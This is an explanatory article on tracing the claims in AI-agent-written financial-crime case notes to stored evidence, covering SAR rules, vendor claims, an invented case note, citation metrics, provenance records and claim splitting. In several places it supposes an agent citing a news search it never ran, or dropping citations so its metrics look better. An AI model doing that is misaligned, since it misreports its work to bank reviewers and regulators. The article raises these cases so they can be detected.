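# Linking claims in AI-written financial-crime case notes to their source evidence

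## What a case note asserts and what a citation must show

Banks must by law watch for money laundering, identify their customers and screen names against sanctions lists. Software runs the first checks and raises alerts. An investigator then looks into each alert and writes a case note recording the findings and conclusions. Banks have begun to give much of this work to AI agents, which are language models that complete a task over several steps by calling tools such as database queries and registry searches. The agent gathers the material and writes the note.

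A language model can state the wrong amount, or attach the right amount to the wrong company, in a sentence that reads as well as a correct one. Developers therefore attach citations, which link each claim to one or more evidence items. A claim is the smallest statement in the note that can be true or false by itself. An evidence item is a stored transaction, registry entry, document passage, image or query result with its own identifier. The reviewer opens the item and compares it with the claim. Case notes contain several kinds of claim, and how much the comparison can establish depends on the kind.

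### From alert to report

US bank supervisors set common standards through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which publishes the manual their examiners use. The manual's chapter *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* (the BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money-laundering statute) divides the handling of suspicious activity into five parts. The bank identifies unusual activity, manages the resulting alerts, decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), completes and files it, and then keeps monitoring and files again if the activity continues.

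In a typical bank, a first analyst looks at the alert and closes it if there is an ordinary explanation. Otherwise the bank opens a case, and a second investigator pulls the customer file, the account history, details of the other parties to the payments, and earlier alerts. On the consultancy KPMG's timeline, the bank files a report within 30 days of detecting the facts, and a report on continuing activity is due on day 150.

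Most alerts never get that far. Industry estimates put false positives at 90 to 95 percent, so the typical case note explains why the bank took no action. KPMG notes that, under FAQs the authorities issued in October 2025, the BSA does not require a bank to document a decision not to file, and a bank that chooses to do so need only satisfy its own risk-based procedures. The FFIEC manual still directs examiners to check whether a bank has procedures for documenting such decisions. The notes that close alerts are thus the most numerous, face the weakest legal requirements and have the fewest outside readers. A false reassurance in one of them, such as a clean result from a news search that the agent never ran, would probably reach nobody beyond the bank's quality staff, its auditors and perhaps an examiner.

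When the bank does file, the SAR's narrative is usually based on the note. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, and from there to investigators. According to FinCEN's *SAR Narrative Guidance Package*, law enforcement agencies rely on the information to investigate money laundering, terrorist financing and other financial crimes. The package's first part, *Guidance on Preparing A Complete & Sufficient Suspicious Activity Report Narrative*, asks filers to be as accurate and complete as possible and to build the text around a few essential elements. FinCEN's later notice on common errors lists five: who, what, when, where and why. The FFIEC manual's guidance on SAR quality adds how.

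According to the same guidance, the narrative is the only free-text area of the form. The rest consists of fields, and FinCEN explains in its answers to filers that the bank must either fill in each critical field or affirmatively mark the information as unknown. The narrative has no such box, so a writer who lacks a fact can leave it out or write around it, and the page still looks finished. This matters for anyone who automates the writing.

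The bank files the narrative without links to the supporting documents, which it keeps for five years and produces when the authorities ask. A detective who reads the narrative therefore sees only its claims, and any check of those claims against the records has to happen inside the bank, before filing.

### What the agent does

An agent receives the alert as text, with instructions and a list of tools. It outputs a request for the account's transactions, and ordinary software runs the query and adds the resulting rows to the model's input. The model may then request the customer file, a registry entry or a news search. After one or more of these rounds, it writes the note. The retrieved rows are still in its input, so the figures it writes will probably be right. But the model generates each sentence piece by piece, and no step in the process copies figures from the rows by rule, so any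 guarantee that they match has to come from the software around the model.

Commercial products already cover most of this chain. Oracle's product documentation page *Red Flag Investigation* describes an "AI Investigator" that collects transactional evidence, analyses it alongside prior cases and writes the narrative. According to The Paypers' *Genpact launches banking analyst suite for AML reviews*, the outsourcing company Genpact has launched a set of cooperating agents that assess the customer's behaviour, analyse transactions, validate the customer's profile and review prior alerts. An analyst approves the result. Genpact projects that the agents will cut handling time by up to 80 percent. Both systems use the bank's earlier work, so an error in one note can become background for a later investigation, where it carries the authority of a closed file.

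### What companies have disclosed

FIS, a US supplier of core banking systems, has made the fullest public commitment to citing individual statements. On 15 October, FIS (2026) announced that its AML Investigations Agent was available to any US bank. FIS built the agent with support from Anthropic, and it runs on Anthropic's Claude models. The agent links each statement to its source, which may be a transaction record, a document or the image of a check. An analyst must explicitly confirm before any case closes. The system logs each recommendation, the reasoning behind it and the analyst's decision.

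The October release describes links attached to "each statement" in one passage and to "every output" in another. In the May announcement from FIS, Jonathan Pelosi, Anthropic's head of financial services, spoke of "every conclusion". These are different units. A developer could attach one link to each paragraph and truthfully claim that every output has a source, even if half the sentences had none. FIS may well mean the strictest reading, but a bank that buys such a system should ask which unit gets a link.

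The performance figures are projections. FIS expects the agent to cut the review time of initial alerts by more than 90 percent, the investigation of escalated cases by about 98 percent and the preparation of SAR narratives by more than 80 percent at Amalgamated Bank, a New York lender. Amalgamated Bank (2026) described itself in May as a design partner in a pilot, and it calculated the percentages by comparing its present workflows with what it expects the agent to do. The Paypers (2026), a trade publication, states that nobody measured them in live use. In late November, PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic's Claude to Work* still described the 98 percent as the two companies' projection. All of these figures concern time. Taken literally, the largest would cut a five-hour investigation to six minutes, and if that includes the analyst's own reading, the analyst will open few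 links.

Starling Bank, in Britain, has given its agent more autonomy and disclosed less about it. The Paypers (2026) reports that the agent takes an alert from the bank's monitoring system, investigates it, produces the audit trail and issues a decision within 17 seconds. The bank has not said how far humans review those decisions, whether the agent runs on an outside company's language model, or what the false-positive rate is. (The Financial Conduct Authority fined Starling in 2024 over its financial-crime controls; until early 2023 the bank had screened customers against only part of the UK sanctions list.) An audit trail is useful, but less so than a set of citations, because a log of forty queries shows what the agent looked at but not which row supports which sentence.

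Not every bank thinks this degree of autonomy is realistic. In *AI governance in AML compliance*, Ifrim (2026) interviewed Osman Saçarçelik, who heads global anti-money-laundering standards at Commerzbank. Saçarçelik sees the practical value of language models in preparatory work that experts then verify. He reports that supervisors increasingly ask how a bank produced an outcome and who challenged it, as well as what the outcome was.

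The consultancy McKinsey has the broadest view across banks, though its evidence comes from its own engagements. The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks' transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*, a news-agency account of McKinsey's October 2026 findings, reports an observed drop of more than 40 percent in human processing time for transaction-monitoring investigations. Agents' reports also scored higher than analysts' for completeness against predefined checklists. McKinsey wants claims linked to their source data so that quality teams, auditors and regulators can review them. It estimates that 30 to 50 percent of a network of agents may have to work on quality assurance and traceability, which suggests that citation is a substantial part of the work.

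As of November 2026, none of these companies appears to have published an error rate for its citations. The closest figures available measure consistency. The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption* reports that, in evaluations cited by McKinsey, agents gave the same answer to the same input in 72 to 100 percent of repeated runs. One bank, testing its customer onboarding, had set minimums of 80 percent accuracy and 70 percent consistency. Those minimums are low for a document that may accuse someone of a crime, and consistency is different from correctness, since an agent that cited the wrong man's conviction on every run would score 100 percent. CafeF's *McKinsey* (2026), a Vietnamese business outlet's account, adds that agents do better where data can settle the matter and worse where the task calls for judgement, such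 as deciding whether adverse information concerns the right person. It also notes that the results come mainly from European banks in 2025 and 2026.

### An invented note

Suppose that an agent at a US bank has investigated a customer, Company A, and has written this:

1. In March 2026 Company A received 14 cash deposits totalling $131,600, each below $10,000.
2. On 30 March it wired $118,000 to Company B in London.
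3. The wire equals 90% of the cash.
4. Companies House lists John Smith as B's director.
5. A 2019 newspaper report says John Smith was convicted of VAT fraud.
6. No adverse media was found on A.
7. The activity does not fit A's declared business.

A reviewer can check the wire in (2) within seconds, because one payment record holds the date, the amount and the recipient. The directorship in (4) is nearly as easy to check, since B has an entry at Companies House, the UK's public register of companies. But directors resign, so the reviewer also needs to know when the agent read the entry.

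The deposit figures in (1) and the percentage in (3) are computed claims, meaning that no single record contains them. A reader can check the percentage by dividing $118,000 by $131,600, which gives 89.7 percent and rounds to 90. The total is harder to check, because fourteen genuine deposit records can add up to $131,600 and the claim will still be wrong if A made a fifteenth deposit that the query missed. The evidence therefore has to include the query as well as the rows it returned.

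The citation to the newspaper report in (5) can show that the paper printed the story, but a court record would be better evidence of whether a court convicted anybody. The sentence is also relevant to the note only if the John Smith in the newspaper is the John Smith who directs B. The agent never wrote that claim down, and a reader who goes from (4) to (5) assumes it without noticing. An identity link like this is a separate claim and needs its own evidence, such as a matching date of birth.

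No document records the absence of bad news about a company, so the only possible evidence for the clean news search in (6) is the search itself: the names the agent entered, the sources it covered, the date, and the empty result. The sentence omits all of these. "No adverse media was found" would be true after a thorough search in three languages, but also after a single query with the company's name misspelt.

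Finally, (7) is a judgement. The agent can cite the customer file, where A declared its business, along with the deposits and the wire. The mismatch between the declared business and these transactions is an inference that no record contains. The citations only give the reviewer the evidence needed to repeat that inference.

Recent US guidance makes this last sentence more important than its place in the note suggests. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and people sometimes split a large sum into smaller deposits to avoid the report, which is known as structuring. Fourteen deposits just under the threshold look like structuring. But FinCEN (2026), in the April revision of its filing instructions, told banks that transactions at or near the threshold are not by themselves enough to require a SAR. The bank must know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer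 designed them to evade the reporting rule. NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators' New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025) sets out the October 2025 answers that this wording comes from, and adds that a bank's programme should still be able to detect structuring. So the deposits in (1), which a citation can establish almost completely, are not enough to require a SAR. The bank also needs a reason to suspect evasion, which here comes mostly from the poor fit with A's business and the supposed fraudster in London, and a citation gives those claims the least support.

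### Four errors and three measures

An agent can go wrong over this note in four ways that call for different checks.

A citation can refer to a record that doesn't exist. For example, the citation on (6) might carry an identifier for a search the agent never ran. A program can catch this by looking up the identifier in the stored evidence, without having to understand the note.

A citation can point to a real record that does not support the claim. The citation on (4) leads to B's genuine entry at Companies House, but the entry shows that John Smith resigned in 2024. The claim is wrong even though the identifier exists and the company and name match, so a person or program has to read the entry and compare it with the claim. A true claim can also have a citation that does not support it. If the agent had attached the newspaper report to the wire in (2), the payment would still be real, but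 the report would not be evidence of it.

A case note can also cite a real record about the wrong person. The newspaper did report in 2019 that a John Smith had been convicted, and the cited article supports (5) word for word, but that John Smith is a plumber in Leeds with no connection to Company B. Comparing the sentence with its source would not reveal the error. Both this error and the stray article on the wire are forms of misattribution, which means attributing a real fact to the wrong source or a real record to the wrong person or company.

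A note can also mislead by leaving something out. Suppose the director and the convicted man are the same person after all, but a court quashed the conviction in 2021. The agent retrieved a later article that reports the ruling but did not use it. Every sentence of the note then matches its source, yet the note is misleading. A checklist of the kind McKinsey describes would catch some omissions, such as the missing identity of the person who handed over the cash, which falls under FinCEN's "who", but no checklist has an item for the quashed conviction.

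Three measures describe how well a note's citations hold up:

- Citation validity is the share of citations that point to an evidence item that exists in the case.
- Evidence support is the share of cited claims that the cited items actually bear out.
- Citation coverage is the share of claims needing evidence that carry a citation.

A version of the note might have six citations, one on every claim except the percentage in (3). Five of the six citations point to a real source, so validity is 83 percent; the search cited for (6) does not exist. Only four of the six support their claims, because the Companies House entry does not support (4) and (6) has no source, so support is 67 percent. If all seven claims are counted as needing evidence, six of them have a citation, so coverage is 86 percent.

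Validity, support and coverage have to be read together, since an agent can raise one at the expense of another. If it drops the citation on (6), the sentence about the clean search is as baseless as before, but validity goes to 100 percent and support to four out of five. Only coverage falls, to five out of seven.

None of these figures accounts for the plumber in Leeds. He affects them only if whoever splits the note into claims also writes out the implied claim that the convicted John Smith is B's director. With that eighth claim, the original six citations cover 75 percent of the claims. If the agent then cites the newspaper article for it, coverage rises to seven out of eight, but support drops to four out of seven, because an article that gives only a common name cannot establish which John Smith it concerns. The quashed conviction changes none of the figures, however finely the note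 is divided, because all three measures are based on the sentences the agent wrote.

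## Storing evidence so that each item can be found again

A program can look up a citation only if the evidence item has been stored. The software around the model therefore has to save each item as soon as a tool returns it. If it waits until the agent has finished the note, it has to guess which of several similar search results the agent used, and a source web page may have changed by then.

Evidence needs more structure than an ordinary log provides. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on recording and tracing what agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that a flat log keeps a tool call, its arguments and its result in one record. Their scheme records the call, as an event with a start and an end, separately from the output, whose content a reader can compare with a claim. The clean news search in claim (6) of the invented note needs both records. Because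 the search found nothing, software that saves only hits would save nothing, so the empty result needs an identifier like any other item.

### What to record with each item

The Companies House entry behind claim (4) could have a record like this:

| Field | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Identifier | C2291/E-014 |
| Source | Companies House, list of Company B's officers |
| Retrieval time | 14 April 2026, 10:15 |
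| Effective date | John Smith, director since 3 May 2021; no resignation shown |
| Content | The register's full response, and the text that the model received |
| Hash | 64 characters, beginning 9f2c |
| Case and party | Case C2291; Company B, recipient of the wire |

The software assigns each item an identifier, which should always refer to the same version of that item. *PROV-DM* (2013), the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for describing where data came from, uses the consortium's own publications as an example. Each address denotes one specific version of a document, which makes it easy to relate the versions to each other. A row's position in a query result is a poor identifier because it changes when the result is sorted differently.

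If the agent reads the register again in May and the entry differs, the software creates a new item and keeps the old one. Wang and colleagues define a relation for this, which marks a record as no longer valid without deleting it. A reviewer needs the old version to understand why the agent wrote what it did.

The store should record both the retrieval time and the effective date, which are easy to confuse. A company register entry that the agent read on 14 April can still list a director who resigned on 10 April, because a company reports a resignation after it happens. With both dates on record, a reviewer who later learns of the resignation can tell that the agent read the register correctly. Payments also have several dates, such as the day the customer gave the order and the day the bank booked it, so the store should label which one "30 March" refers to.

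The content field holds both the text a tool retrieved and the text it passed to the model, because tools often shorten or reformat what they retrieve. Suppose a news tool passes on only the first 2,000 words of an article, and the last paragraph reports a successful appeal. A reviewer who opens the full article will think that the agent ignored the appeal, when the model never received that paragraph. Fixing this requires a different tool, whereas an agent that ignores evidence it has received needs a different model or better instructions.

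A hash is a short string that a standard function computes from a file. The common function SHA-256 always gives 64 characters, and changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different string. The software computes the hash when it stores the item, and anyone can compute it again later. If the two hashes match, the file hasn't changed since it was stored. Before hashing transaction rows, the bank has to choose one format for them, because 118000 and 118,000.00 are the same amount but have different hashes.

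An employee who can edit a file can usually also replace a hash in the same database. The bank can keep the hashes in a system that the investigations team cannot write to. It can also include in each log entry the hash of the entry before it, so that deleting or reordering entries breaks the chain. Wang and colleagues found little of this in the research they surveyed. The published descriptions of the logging and provenance systems report no signatures or other protection against tampering, so whoever operates the agent could edit or cut the log afterwards. The survey considers this adequate for debugging, where the same people write and read the log, but inadequate for an audit. (None of these protections would reveal that a document was forged or mistaken before the bank stored it.)

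### Keeping each case separate

A bank's database holds the payments of all its customers, and a citation to another customer's $118,000 wire would look normal. The software should therefore add the customer's account numbers from the case file to every query itself, so that the model cannot choose whose records it receives. When a program looks up an identifier, it should search only the current case. Otherwise it would accept a real item from somebody else's file as a valid citation.

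The case also needs records about parties other than Company A. The Companies House entry is about B, and the newspaper report is about a John Smith. Each item therefore needs a label naming the party it is about, and the software should log when the agent adds a new party to the case. The label is only a working assumption until the bank confirms that the item is about that party.

Earlier investigations, which the Oracle and Genpact systems both use, are harder to handle. The store should mark any sentence from an old note as such, with its case number and date, and link it to the original record if the bank still has it. Wang and colleagues similarly advise that agents with long-term memory keep each remembered fact with its source, the time it was written and its later updates, because something a user typed deserves a different degree of trust from a tool's output. Neither of the two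 memory benchmarks in their catalogue tests whether an agent can trace a remembered fact to its source.

The evidence store also creates a privacy problem because it holds customers' payments, identity documents and past suspicions about them in one place. The survey recommends controlling access, limiting retention and disclosing only the necessary parts. It also notes that these measures conflict with protection against tampering, because the bank may remove the material that an auditor would check. As a possible compromise, it suggests protecting the structure of the record, which shows what items exist and in what order. An auditor could then detect a missing item without reading the others.

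### Live links and stored copies

Sanctions lists give the strongest reason to store copies. OFAC, the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, keeps only the active versions of its lists. It also publishes archives of changes, which go back to 1994 for its main list, so a bank could reconstruct the list for a given day by working through the additions and removals. One OFAC bulletin, for example, announces both new counter-terrorism designations and the removal of counter-narcotics ones. A reviewer who follows a live link in October to check a match from April may not find the name.

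A working link can lead to outdated information, as with the UK's old sanctions list. On 28 January 2026, the UK Sanctions List became the only source of current UK designations (UK government, *Moving to a single list for UK sanctions designations, 28 January 2026*). The Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) keeps its older Consolidated List online for reference but no longer updates it. The old list's search page still works, with a notice that it covers only designations made up to that date. A person would probably read the notice, but a tool that extracts only the search results would omit it. If the agent had used the old search page to screen Company B in April, it would have missed any designation made in February or March, and its citation would have led to a real search that returned no matches.

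The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, saw the same risk for law firms and told them in its *UK sanctions screening update* (2026) to replace any links to the old list. The addresses for downloading that list had also changed, and OFSI's *Financial sanctions targets* page asked users to replace any earlier links to the files.

A stored copy has the opposite weakness, because it never receives a correction. Suppose the newspaper added a line to its 2019 report in 2021, after a court quashed John Smith's conviction. An agent that relies on a copy from 2019 would miss the line, and so would a reviewer who checks only that copy. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) describes a similar situation, in which an author changes an article after a reader has quoted a fact from it. The primer treats the web page and each of its versions as separate entities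 and links them. A bank can do the same by citing the version that the agent read and keeping the live address beside it. The reviewer checks the note against the copy and then opens the link to see whether anything has changed. For sanctions, the software can repeat the search before the case closes.

### What the citation should open

A citation should lead to the relevant part of an item, because a reviewer with a hundred alerts to get through will not read a forty-page document to find one figure. For a transaction, it should lead to the row showing the amount, date, counterparty and the bank's own payment reference. The row should also show the payment's status, since a reversed payment can look much like a completed one. For a registry extract, the citation should lead to the line about the officer and include any resignation date, because "John Smith, director" alone can make a former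 director look like a current one.

A citation to a news article should open at the cited sentence. The store should keep the article's text, its publication date and the date of its last update. It should also keep an image of the page, because plain text can lose a correction notice above the headline or a caption that identifies the person in the photograph.

A scanned document is an image, so a computer can't search its text directly. The usual approach is to run text-extraction software, which returns each word with its page number and the coordinates of a rectangle around it. The agent then works from the extracted words. The store should keep the coordinates so that the citation can open the page with the right region highlighted.

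Software can misread a scanned document, and comparing the note with the extracted text will not catch the error. Suppose that Company A justified its wire with a scanned invoice for $113,000, and the software read the 3 as an 8. The agent writes that the invoice matches the $118,000 wire and cites the invoice. A reviewer or automatic support check that uses only the extracted text would find nothing wrong, because the text agrees with the note. The citation should therefore open the image beside the extracted text so that a reviewer can see the error. The item's record should also name the software and version that produced the text. If the bank later finds that one version misread certain digits, it can look up every note that relied on text from that version.

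Extraction software can also read every character correctly but still put the words in the wrong order. In a bank statement with separate columns for money in and money out, software that misses the column boundary can record a payment as a deposit. A region covering only the amount would hide this mistake, so the region should include the row and the column heading.

Some models read images directly, without separate extraction software. They can still misread a digit, and there may be no intermediate text to check. The developer can have the model write out the number and where it appears before using it, and store that transcription with the image.

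A cheque is a partial exception because it states the amount in both figures and words. A program can compare the two with each other and with the bank's own transaction row, and flag any difference. The payee's name appears only once, often in handwriting, so an extraction error there is more likely to go unnoticed and can lead the agent to search for the wrong person. The store should keep both sides of the cheque because the endorsement on the back can show who paid it in.

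### From the core banking system to the agent

The transaction row that the agent retrieves is usually a copy. The core banking system, which keeps the accounts, records the wire. A scheduled program then copies it into a data warehouse, where other programs may convert currencies, join tables or remove duplicates. The agent queries the result. The record of these steps is called data lineage.

Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027), in *DataTrace*, show how an error can pass along this path undetected. In their worked example, an exchange-rate table supplies the previous day's rates. The payments table uses them to convert amounts into dollars, the revenue table adds up the payments, and a dashboard shows $124 million instead of $127 million. No test fails and no program reports an error. If Company A's wire had gone through a similar conversion, an error of the same proportion would change $118,000 by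 about $2,800, and a citation to the warehouse row would confirm the wrong figure.

Kwok and colleagues also tested whether language models could find such faults in 83 working data environments. Seven commercial models named the right cause in 48 percent of cases on average. On average, 18 percent of a model's correct answers came after it had inspected less than half of the accepted path of evidence. The test accepts only one path per case, so it may count some legitimate routes as unsupported. A bank should still not expect an agent investigating money laundering to notice a fault in the data warehouse, so it is safer to record the lineage automatically. Kwok and colleagues extract the connections between tables from the database's catalogue and query code, which requires no judgement by a model.

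The W3C standard provides a vocabulary for writing lineage down. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a payment record. An activity occurs over a period of time and uses or produces entities, as a query does. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, so the term is much wider here than in "AI agent". With invented identifiers, the wire in claim (2) looks like this:

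```
entity(core:wire-5521)
activity(wh:load-0331, 2026-03-31T02:00:00, 2026-03-31T02:20:00)
used(wh:load-0331, core:wire-5521, 2026-03-31T02:04:00)
entity(wh:row-90417)
wasGeneratedBy(wh:row-90417, wh:load-0331, 2026-03-31T02:19:00)
wasDerivedFrom(wh:row-90417, core:wire-5521)

activity(c2291:call-07, 2026-04-14T10:12:00, 2026-04-14T10:12:03)
used(c2291:call-07, wh:row-90417, 2026-04-14T10:12:01)
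entity(c2291:E-007, [ex:amount="118000.00", ex:date="2026-03-30"])
wasGeneratedBy(c2291:E-007, c2291:call-07, 2026-04-14T10:12:03)
wasDerivedFrom(c2291:E-007, wh:row-90417)

agent(bank:investigator-3, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])
wasAssociatedWith(c2291:call-07, bank:investigator-3, -)
```

The first block describes the night of 31 March, when a loading program read the wire from the core system and produced a warehouse row. The second block describes 14 April, when the AI agent's seventh tool call read that row and produced evidence item E-007, which the note cites. The last two lines assign the call to version 3 of the bank's investigation software. A reviewer who doubts the amount can follow the chain back to the core system. If the data team learns that the 31 March load was faulty, they can follow the chain forwards to find every case that used one of its rows. For a total such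 as the sum of the fourteen deposits, the chain also includes the query that produced it.

The standard distinguishes "used" from "derived from" because an activity can use something that its result doesn't derive from. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. Similarly, an agent may have forty items in its input when it writes a sentence that depends on one of them. W3C leaves it to others to determine which items a result derives from.

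### What agent systems record and omit

The lines above don't record that E-007 supports claim (2), and the standard has no relation for this. Wang and colleagues compared the standard with what agents need and settled on nine relations. Three come from the standard unchanged, and four are stricter versions of relations already in it. The other two, support and contradiction, are new, because establishing either requires somebody to compare the contents of two items.

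The survey also grades connections by how they came about. Software can record directly that a call produced an item. A person or a model can judge afterwards that the item supports a claim. The agent can also assert that support by attaching a citation, which the survey ranks as the weakest kind. If a bank displays all three as identical links, its reviewers can't tell a logged fact from the agent's own assertion.

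Existing research systems that check whether evidence supports an answer mostly compare the finished text with retrieved documents and give little coverage to tools, while those that follow data through tool calls often do not connect it to individual claims. A case note needs both functions, since most of its evidence arrives through tools and its readers check it claim by claim. None of the 25 benchmark entries in the survey's catalogue tests the whole chain from source to claim. The authors chose the works by following citations from fifteen starting points, without an independent second coder, and they warn that a type of system missing from their tables may still exist. The survey covers papers, preprints and standards, so readers can learn little from it about the commercial products that banks buy.

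The survey advises developers of auditable agents to log each step and spend the rest of the budget on a way to replay runs and a consistent procedure for judging support. Replaying a run with an item removed can show whether the agent's next step depended on that item. The procedure is needed because no log, however detailed, can directly record whether an item supports a claim.

There is no agreed measure of how complete an agent's record is, because the missing part is unrecorded. The survey suggests running the agent inside a reference system that records everything and comparing the two records. A bank can do a simpler version in daily use by comparing the items in a case with the logs that its databases and search providers keep of the requests they receive. If a request from the agent has no matching item in the case, the store is missing that evidence.

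## Splitting the note into claims that can be checked

Once every evidence item has an identifier, an agent can cite one at the end of each sentence, but that is too coarse for a case note. Sentence (2) of the invented note, "On 30 March it wired $118,000 to Company B in London", contains five facts: who sent the money, when, how much, to whom, and where the recipient is. The payment record supports the first four. If it gives no address for B, nothing supports "London", but the citation at the end appears to cover the whole sentence.

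Language models often put several facts in one sentence, and some of those facts may be unsupported. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had three systems write short biographies and checked each fact against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 facts on average, and 40 percent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. The search engine Perplexity put citations on 36.0 percent of its supported sentences and 37.6 percent of its unsupported ones, so a citation didn't indicate whether a sentence was accurate. Newer models make fewer errors, but a citation on a whole sentence still doesn't show which of its facts the source contains.

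Under some scoring rules, a sentence can pass even if one of its claims is unsupported. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), a test of AI-written research summaries, counts a citation as precise if the source supports at least one claim in the sentence. Sentence (2) would pass with "London" unsupported, although the benchmark's separate coverage score requires support for every claim. Automatic checkers can be too lenient in the same way. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a model tended to accept a complex statement on partial evidence when it did not split the statement into smaller claims.

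### From sentences to claims

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a procedure called Claimify. A language model reads each sentence with its neighbours and discards anything unverifiable. It then uses the context to resolve ambiguous words. If readers would probably disagree about what the sentence means, it extracts nothing. Otherwise, it splits the sentence into claims that each make sense alone, with anything it inferred from the context in square brackets.

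In sentence (2), "it" becomes "Company A" and "30 March" needs a year. "In London" is harder to resolve, because it could mean that B has its office there or only that the bank account that received the money is there, and the difference would matter to an investigator. Claimify would set the sentence aside if the context didn't settle which was meant. A bank can do better by having the agent rewrite the sentence, since the agent wrote it and still has the evidence.

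Where to stop splitting is less obvious. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a sentence about California's ban on plastic bags could eventually yield the claim "California exists". In a study by Min and colleagues, fact-checkers revising the facts a model had split merged 34 percent of them and split only 18 percent further. A workable rule for case notes is to split where the parts need different evidence. The sender, date, amount and recipient of the wire should stay in one claim. If the software separated "A wired $118,000" from "A wired money to B", a different payment could support each claim.

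Each claim then needs a type, which determines what counts as evidence for it. The invented note splits like this:

| Claim | Type | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Company A received 14 cash deposits in March 2026. | Computed | The query and the rows it returned |
| 1b. They totalled $131,600. | Computed | The same query and rows |
| 1c. Each was below $10,000. | Computed | The same query and rows |
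| 2a. On 30 March 2026 A wired $118,000 to Company B. | Record | The payment record |
| 2b. B has its registered office in London. | Record | B's entry at Companies House |
| 3. The wire equals 90% of the cash, rounded. | Computed | Claims 1b and 2a, and the division |
| 4. On 14 April 2026 Companies House listed a John Smith as B's director. | Record | The officer's entry, with its retrieval time |
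| 5a. A 2019 newspaper report says that a court convicted a John Smith of VAT fraud. | Reported statement | The sentence in the article |
| 5b. He is the John Smith who directs B. | Identity link | Matching details, such as a date of birth |
| 6. The agent's searches found no adverse media on A. | Absence | The search record |
| 7. The activity does not fit A's declared business. | Judgement | The facts compared, and the bank's policy |

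Splitting the note turned its seven sentences into eleven claims. A support rate based on eleven claims is not comparable with one based on seven sentences, so a bank that tests two products has to split both sets of notes by the same rule.

At least one financial-crime system already works roughly this way. *Source of Wealth Identification*, a student poster by Ranasinghe, describes a platform Deloitte built to check where private-banking clients' money came from. The platform splits the AI's output into single claims and searches the client's documents for a passage that supports each one. If it finds none, it marks the claim "Not Verified". The poster gives no error rates. Because no client document contains (6) or (7), such a system without claim types would probably mark both as unverified in every note, however careful the work behind them, and reviewers would soon learn to ignore the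 mark.

### Which claims need evidence

Researchers have mostly studied this question for encyclopedias and research reports, and their exemptions suit case notes poorly. *ReportBench* (2025), a test of AI research agents, collects uncited statements that are specific and checkable. It exempts opinions, analysis, common knowledge and vague statements. It would exempt claim (7) as analysis and might exempt (6) as vague, although the bank's decision to close or report the case may depend on both. Claimify's first step could also discard (7).

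Models are also unreliable at deciding what needs a citation. *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages* (Quaremba, Rechkemmer and colleagues, 2026) tested them on sentences from Wikipedia's best articles. Half of the sentences needed a citation under the site's rules. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified about 75 to 82 percent of the English sentences correctly, depending on the instructions. Small models trained for this one task reached 89 to 90 percent. In German, the two large models scored between 50 and 60 percent, where guessing would score 50.

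Claim (3) follows from two earlier claims. Linking it to them takes little effort and saves the reviewer from guessing which figures the agent divided. The link is useful even though claim (3) resembles the sentences that Wikipedia allows without a citation because their source is obvious, such as a plot summary that relies on the film.

A bank can avoid most of these decisions by requiring evidence for every claim and listing the few exceptions, such as a statement of what the bank will do next. A reviewer loses a few seconds on an unnecessary citation, but might never check a claim that the software wrongly exempted.

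### How splitting changes the meaning

Splitting can remove a qualifier. If the software shortens (5a) to "John Smith was convicted of VAT fraud", it turns a claim about what a newspaper printed into a claim about what a court did. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a splitter extracts "Miller has been described as an architect" from a sentence calling Miller "the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies". A search then finds false support for the extracted claim in a page about John Miller, who designs buildings.

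Splitting can also create a claim that the author never made. Instructing the model to make each claim stand alone adds to this risk because it encourages the model to explain who John Smith is. The model may take that explanation from the previous sentence and write (5a) as "John Smith, director of Company B, was convicted of VAT fraud". The claim then includes an identity link that nobody has checked. Claimify's square brackets would at least show that "director of Company B" came from the context. It is safer to write "a John Smith" and list the link separately, as in (5b).

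Metropolitansky and Larson measured how often such additions happen. They used GPT-4o to run Claimify and three other methods on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot, then had the same model judge whether each claim followed from the text. About 99 percent of Claimify's claims did, compared with 89 percent for the weakest method. The method with the highest score, 99.2 percent, captured only 56 percent of the checkable details, while Claimify captured 88 percent. A splitter can therefore score well on this measure by omitting details, which then never get checked.

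More recent work still finds these faults. *VetScore* (2026), a system for checking veterinary answers, includes a manual review of 120 split passages. Eleven (9 percent) had problems: five slightly changed the meaning, three remained partly unsplit, two left a reference such as a pronoun unresolved, and one produced uninformative claims. Correcting them hardly changed the average score, but even one altered claim matters in a financial-crime case note, where it may accuse someone of a crime.

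*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) is designed to keep the qualifiers by storing them separately. Each claim has a core of subject, relation and object, with the time, place or condition attached. For the wire, the core would be "Company A, wired $118,000 to, Company B" and the qualifier "date: 30 March 2026". If the date is wrong, the checker can flag it without rejecting the rest of the claim. On long answers about varied subjects, two judge models classified about 98 percent of these claims as following from the text, compared with 91 to 93 percent for a method that used only the three-part core.

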